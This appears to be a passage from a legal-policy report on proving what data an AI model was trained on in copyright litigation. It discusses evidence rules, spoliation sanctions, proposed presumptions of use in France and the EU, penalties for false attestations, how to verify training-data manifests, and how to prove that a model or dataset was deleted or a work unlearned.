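Extraction should usually pass, because the expert can show the jury the book and the output side by side. Membership inference is more doubtful. Ertan and colleagues model a copyright dispute as an exchange between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge who never sees the training data. They argue that a test can't be reliable evidence if the developer could have defeated it by paraphrasing the data before training.

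That standard seems too strict for an actual lawsuit. A US judge can order access to the data and ask whether this developer paraphrased anything. Paraphrasing mostly makes the test miss works that the model trained on, so it is a poor reason to exclude a positive result. Near-copies and badly matched comparison texts are better reasons because they cause false positives. A judge should not let an expert tell a jury that the model trained on a disputed work unless the expert can give an error rate for similar works.

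The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has also considered a proposed Rule 707, which would hold machine output offered without an expert to the Rule 702 standards. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, and public comments closed on 16 February 2026. Furman reports that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and in May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now.

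The redraft of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 covers only artificial intelligence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and it requires notice to the other side. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the redraft for autumn 2026 and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version can take effect before mid-2029.

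The redraft of Rule 707 defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that hashes files or checks signatures does none of these, so the rule probably wouldn't cover it. The rule might cover a similarity score from an AI tool that a paralegal ran. But both sides in training data cases nearly always call experts, so the rule would change little for them.

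### When a developer has lost the data

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs the loss of electronic evidence. It applies only if all of these are true:

1. The party should have kept the data because it faced or expected a lawsuit.
2. It lost the data because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Further discovery can't restore or replace the data.

If the loss harms the opponent, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The harshest sanctions, such as instructing the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable or deciding the case against the party that lost it, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, confirmed in Hoffer v. Tellone (2025) that even gross negligence isn't enough.

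A plaintiff will often struggle to meet these conditions. If a developer deleted pirated books a year before anyone sued, she has to show that it expected a lawsuit when it deleted them. If the developer later recovers most of the files, it can argue that nothing is missing. The best evidence of intent may be in messages to lawyers, which the developer can usually withhold. A February 2026 ruling protected OpenAI's messages about its deleted book datasets, and *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies* (Whitford, 2026) describes the ruling as reassuring for AI companies. According to News Plaintiffs, the writers suing OpenAI planned their own motion over those datasets.

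A judge has more freedom when a party has disobeyed an order, because Rule 37(b) allows the court to treat a disputed fact as established without finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of evidence. This helps explain why the news publishers rely on Rule 37(b) as well as Rule 37(e). A rightsholder should therefore ask early for an order that names the datasets, manifests and checkpoints to keep.

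None of this helps if the developer never made a record. Rule 37(e) covers only the loss of data that existed, so a court can't use it to sanction a developer for training without logs.

### Presuming that a work was used

Some legislators want developers to bear the risk of a missing record. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer trained on a novel, and neither side can offer more evidence. The novelist would normally lose. If the law presumed that the developer had used the book, the developer would have to show that it hadn't, so the novelist would win on that point.

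In December 2025, six French senators, including Laure Darcos, proposed a bill under which a court in a civil case would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) quotes the bill's single article.

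The Sénat, France's upper house, argues that the bill would correct an imbalance of information and restore "equality of arms" in court. The bill's sponsors also hope it will push developers to negotiate licences, after national talks between the two sides failed. According to *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works* (Szczepanski, 2026), the Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, gave the bill a generally favourable opinion.

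The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026. A committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, approved the article unchanged by early June, then backed a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time, so it is not yet law.

Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues against the presumption of use in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026). He objects that a resemblance between a work and an output could trigger the presumption, although works of the same genre or period often resemble each other. He expects opportunistic lawsuits and thinks a developer could never prove that it had not used a given work "among billions of parameters". The Conseil d'État had mentioned that a court could appoint an expert, but Rudoni replies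 that the presumption is unnecessary because a claimant can already ask for one.

Rudoni is right that resemblance is a weak trigger for the presumption, since a model can learn a plot from reviews. His argument about parameters is less convincing, because the developer would look for the work in its training data, not in the weights. A developer with a complete record from before training could make a good case that the work was absent. If there is no such record, the developer may well be unable to do so, an appointed expert would also have little to examine, and the presumption would decide the case. This would be hardest on developers of existing models and on those who built on someone else's model. The digital industry has warned that some models could leave France but has not named any (Boero, 2026, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*).

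The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, calls on the Commission to propose a presumption with a different trigger, a provider's failure to fully meet its transparency duties. A rightsholder who won would also recover reasonable legal costs from the provider. Parliament adopted the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026), but it isn't binding.

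This version gives developers a reason to keep records, since full disclosure would avoid the presumption. How many developers could avoid it depends on what counts as full. The European Parliament wants an itemised list of every protected work used in training, which is far more detailed than the current EU summary. If a law adopted that standard, nearly every large provider would start out subject to the presumption.

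The Commission has not agreed to propose such a presumption. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) promises only to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" that would help rightsholders get information. In the United States, the pending TRAIN Act would presume copying only if a developer ignored a subpoena, a much narrower trigger.

Even if a court presumes that the developer used the novel, the novelist might still have to show where the copying took place, and the developer could still argue that an exception or a licence covered it.

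### What a false statement costs

The penalty for a false attestation depends heavily on where the developer makes it and on what the other side must prove about the developer's state of mind.

| Statement | What the other side has to show | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn declaration in a US federal court | The witness knew that it was false, and it mattered to the case | Up to five years in prison for the witness |
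| Discovery response signed by a lawyer | Nobody made a reasonable inquiry first | Legal costs and other sanctions |
| Claim to the public in California | It was likely to mislead | State penalties of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Claim to consumers anywhere in the US | It was misleading on a point that mattered to them | An FTC order, with penalties of over $50,000 per violation for breaking it |
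| Answer to the EU's AI Office | The provider was at least negligent in giving incorrect or misleading information | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Prison is the most severe penalty for lying under oath, but prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases over civil lawsuits, and the law is narrow. In Bronston v. United States (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had once had one in Zurich, and didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because a literally true answer isn't perjury, even if it misleads. An engineer who swears that "the publisher's file" was not in the training data could also avoid a perjury conviction if the developer had trained on a scan of the same book. Lawyers should therefore ask whether the developer used the text of the work in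 any form, from any source and at any stage of training.

The California penalty is tiny compared with copyright damages of up to $150,000 per work. A developer that compared only these figures would gain by concealing a pirated library. The EU fine is large enough that it could remove this incentive. For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, as much as the Bartz settlement. But the AI Office would have to discover the falsehood, and it doesn't check individual works. The risk that a former employee will contradict the statement is probably a stronger deterrent than any penalty for a single document.

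### Why accurate records can be expensive

An accurate manifest can help plaintiffs sue an honest developer. The plaintiffs' lawyers in Bartz built their case on files that Anthropic had kept, and a signed manifest listing titles and acquisition routes would have saved them much of the work. A company's lawyers may reasonably conclude that it is safest not to create one.

Legislators could offer a safe harbour in return for good records. US copyright law already does something similar for online platforms, which can avoid damages for their users' infringements if they remove material on request and meet other conditions. A version for AI might limit damages to $200 per work if the developer had logged a complete manifest before training and answered owners' queries truthfully. US law now reserves that reduced minimum for innocent infringers. For the 482,460 works in Bartz, damages would come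 to about $96 million. A rich company might accept that price, pirate the books and document them well. The safe harbour should therefore exclude copies that the developer knew were illegal, although this would weaken the developer's incentive to record them.

A law requiring AI developers to keep training logs would make it an offence to train without them. This would close a gap in Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets courts sanction parties for losing electronic records but not for never creating them. Securities brokers in the United States already have a similar duty. They must keep many business records for up to six years, and regulators can fine them for missing records without proving what those records contained. Since 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to preserve staff messages on private apps.

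Under EU law, a provider based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, who must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. That documentation describes the training data but needn't include a manifest or hashes. The European Parliament also wants AI companies to keep detailed records of their crawling. A useful record-keeping duty would specify the fields to record, require an outside timestamp before training, and last at least as long as people can sue. It would cost a small developer more, relative to its income, than a large one, though storing hashes costs little compared with training.

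Either approach could be easier to accept if the manifest stayed confidential. A neutral custodian could hold it and release only the entries that match a claimant's own works.

### A manifest that omits the novel

Suppose the novelist sues over a chatbot, and the developer offers a signed manifest of its training data that doesn't list her book. The judge accepts the manifest as authentic and as a business record, but still has to decide how much it proves.

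A court or regulator should first check who signed the manifest. If an engineer's script signed it with a key on the engineer's laptop, almost anyone on the team could have made a false one. A signature from a key controlled by an independent cloud company is much stronger evidence. Lawyers challenging the manifest should also question someone who can explain how the system filled in each field. Even an independent signer can vouch only for what passed through its system, so its signature doesn't prove that the labels describing each file's source are correct.

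The manifest is dated 3 March 2025, a week before training began. The developer's own software wrote that date, so it proves little unless an outside service also timestamped the manifest's hash. If one did, the judge can rule out later editing. She should then ask whether the developer logged other manifests for the same run, since it could have prepared several and submitted the most convenient one. The timestamp also doesn't show that the developer trained on this dataset.

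To test completeness, an expert can compare the manifest with the training logs. Suppose the manifest accounts for 5.2 trillion tokens, including repeats, but the logs show that the model processed 5.5 trillion. The developer would have to explain the missing 300 billion tokens, which could hold more than two million novels. Matching totals would be evidence against large omissions, but not against the omission of a plaintiff's book, which at roughly 130,000 tokens would be about one part in 42 million of the run. The judge should also check that the manifest covers midtraining and post-training, and that the training machines couldn't read from any other storage. If nobody enforced that restriction, the model could have been trained on an undeclared folder.

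The developer's expert says that the hash of the publisher's e-book matches nothing in the manifest. That is very weak evidence, because a pirate's scan or a cleaned copy would have a different hash. The judge should order a search of the training text for several hundred distinctive sentences from all parts of the novel. If the search finds none, the data is unlikely to contain a full copy in English. It could still contain a translation, or summaries or flashcards that a model wrote from the book. Whether those matter depends on the novelist's claim, since copyright protects her expression and not the bare facts of the plot.

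The evidence so far concerns only a dataset, so the developer also has to show that this data produced the weights of the chatbot now on sale. It could do so with a report from secure hardware or by letting an expert re-run randomly chosen segments of training. An expert who re-runs 1% of the segments has only a 1% chance of finding a single altered one, so this check could easily miss one extra book. The developer should also produce the hash of the deployed model and a record of every update since training, because the manifest may otherwise describe an earlier version.

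Finally, the judge should ask whether the developer started from another model or trained on text that another model wrote. If so, the novel could have influenced the chatbot through data that the manifest never covered. The developer can close this gap for its own earlier models by providing their manifests, but for an outside supplier's model it may have only the supplier's word.

Rough numbers can help the judge combine the answers. Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer used the book. If the developer didn't use it, there would be a 95% chance that the manifest would omit it. If the developer did use it, a weak manifest with no outside timestamp and no text search might still omit it 30% of the time. A manifest without the book would then lower the chance that the developer used it to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.95), or 24%. With good answers to all the questions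 above, the 30% might shrink to 3%, and the chance that the developer used the book would fall to about 3%. These inputs are guesses, but they show that the manifest's value depends almost entirely on how easily it could have omitted a book the developer used, whether by mistake or on purpose.

Other evidence can outweigh a signed training data manifest. If a chatbot with its web search off reproduces twenty pages of a novel that the manifest doesn't list, the judge should conclude that the manifest is wrong, incomplete or about a different model, even if the signature is valid.

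### Proving that a dataset or model is gone

Some remedies require a company to delete data or models, which creates a new fact to prove, namely whether it did so. The Bartz settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, but not its models. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. European privacy regulators can also order a developer to erase an unlawful dataset or, in some cases, the model trained on it.

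A certificate of destruction is a claim that no copy of the files remains anywhere in the company. Copies may survive in backups, in a contractor's account or in a cleaned dataset with a different name. If the developer keeps hashes of the files and of their standardized text, an examiner can search the remaining storage for both the originals and processed copies.

Deleting a model also requires a record of the models derived from it. The developer may have fine-tuned other models from it or trained them on its output, and an order should specify whether those must be deleted too. If the developer published the weights, it can delete its own copies but can't recall those that others have downloaded.

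A developer may propose to keep the model but remove the influence of the disputed data, which is known as machine unlearning. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* argues that nobody can verify this from the final weights alone, because training with and without a given record can lead to the same weights. A membership test that no longer detects the work is also poor evidence of removal, because such tests miss most works that were used in training. The examiner therefore has to check the developer's unlearning procedure.

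Retraining from a checkpoint that predates the disputed data is the easiest procedure to verify. If a pirated collection first entered Olmo 3 during midtraining, for example, the developer could return to the last pretraining checkpoint and repeat only the later stages, leaving the collection out. An examiner would need the original data log to confirm that the collection wasn't used earlier, and could then re-run parts of the new training to check it. A developer without that log might have to start again from random weights.
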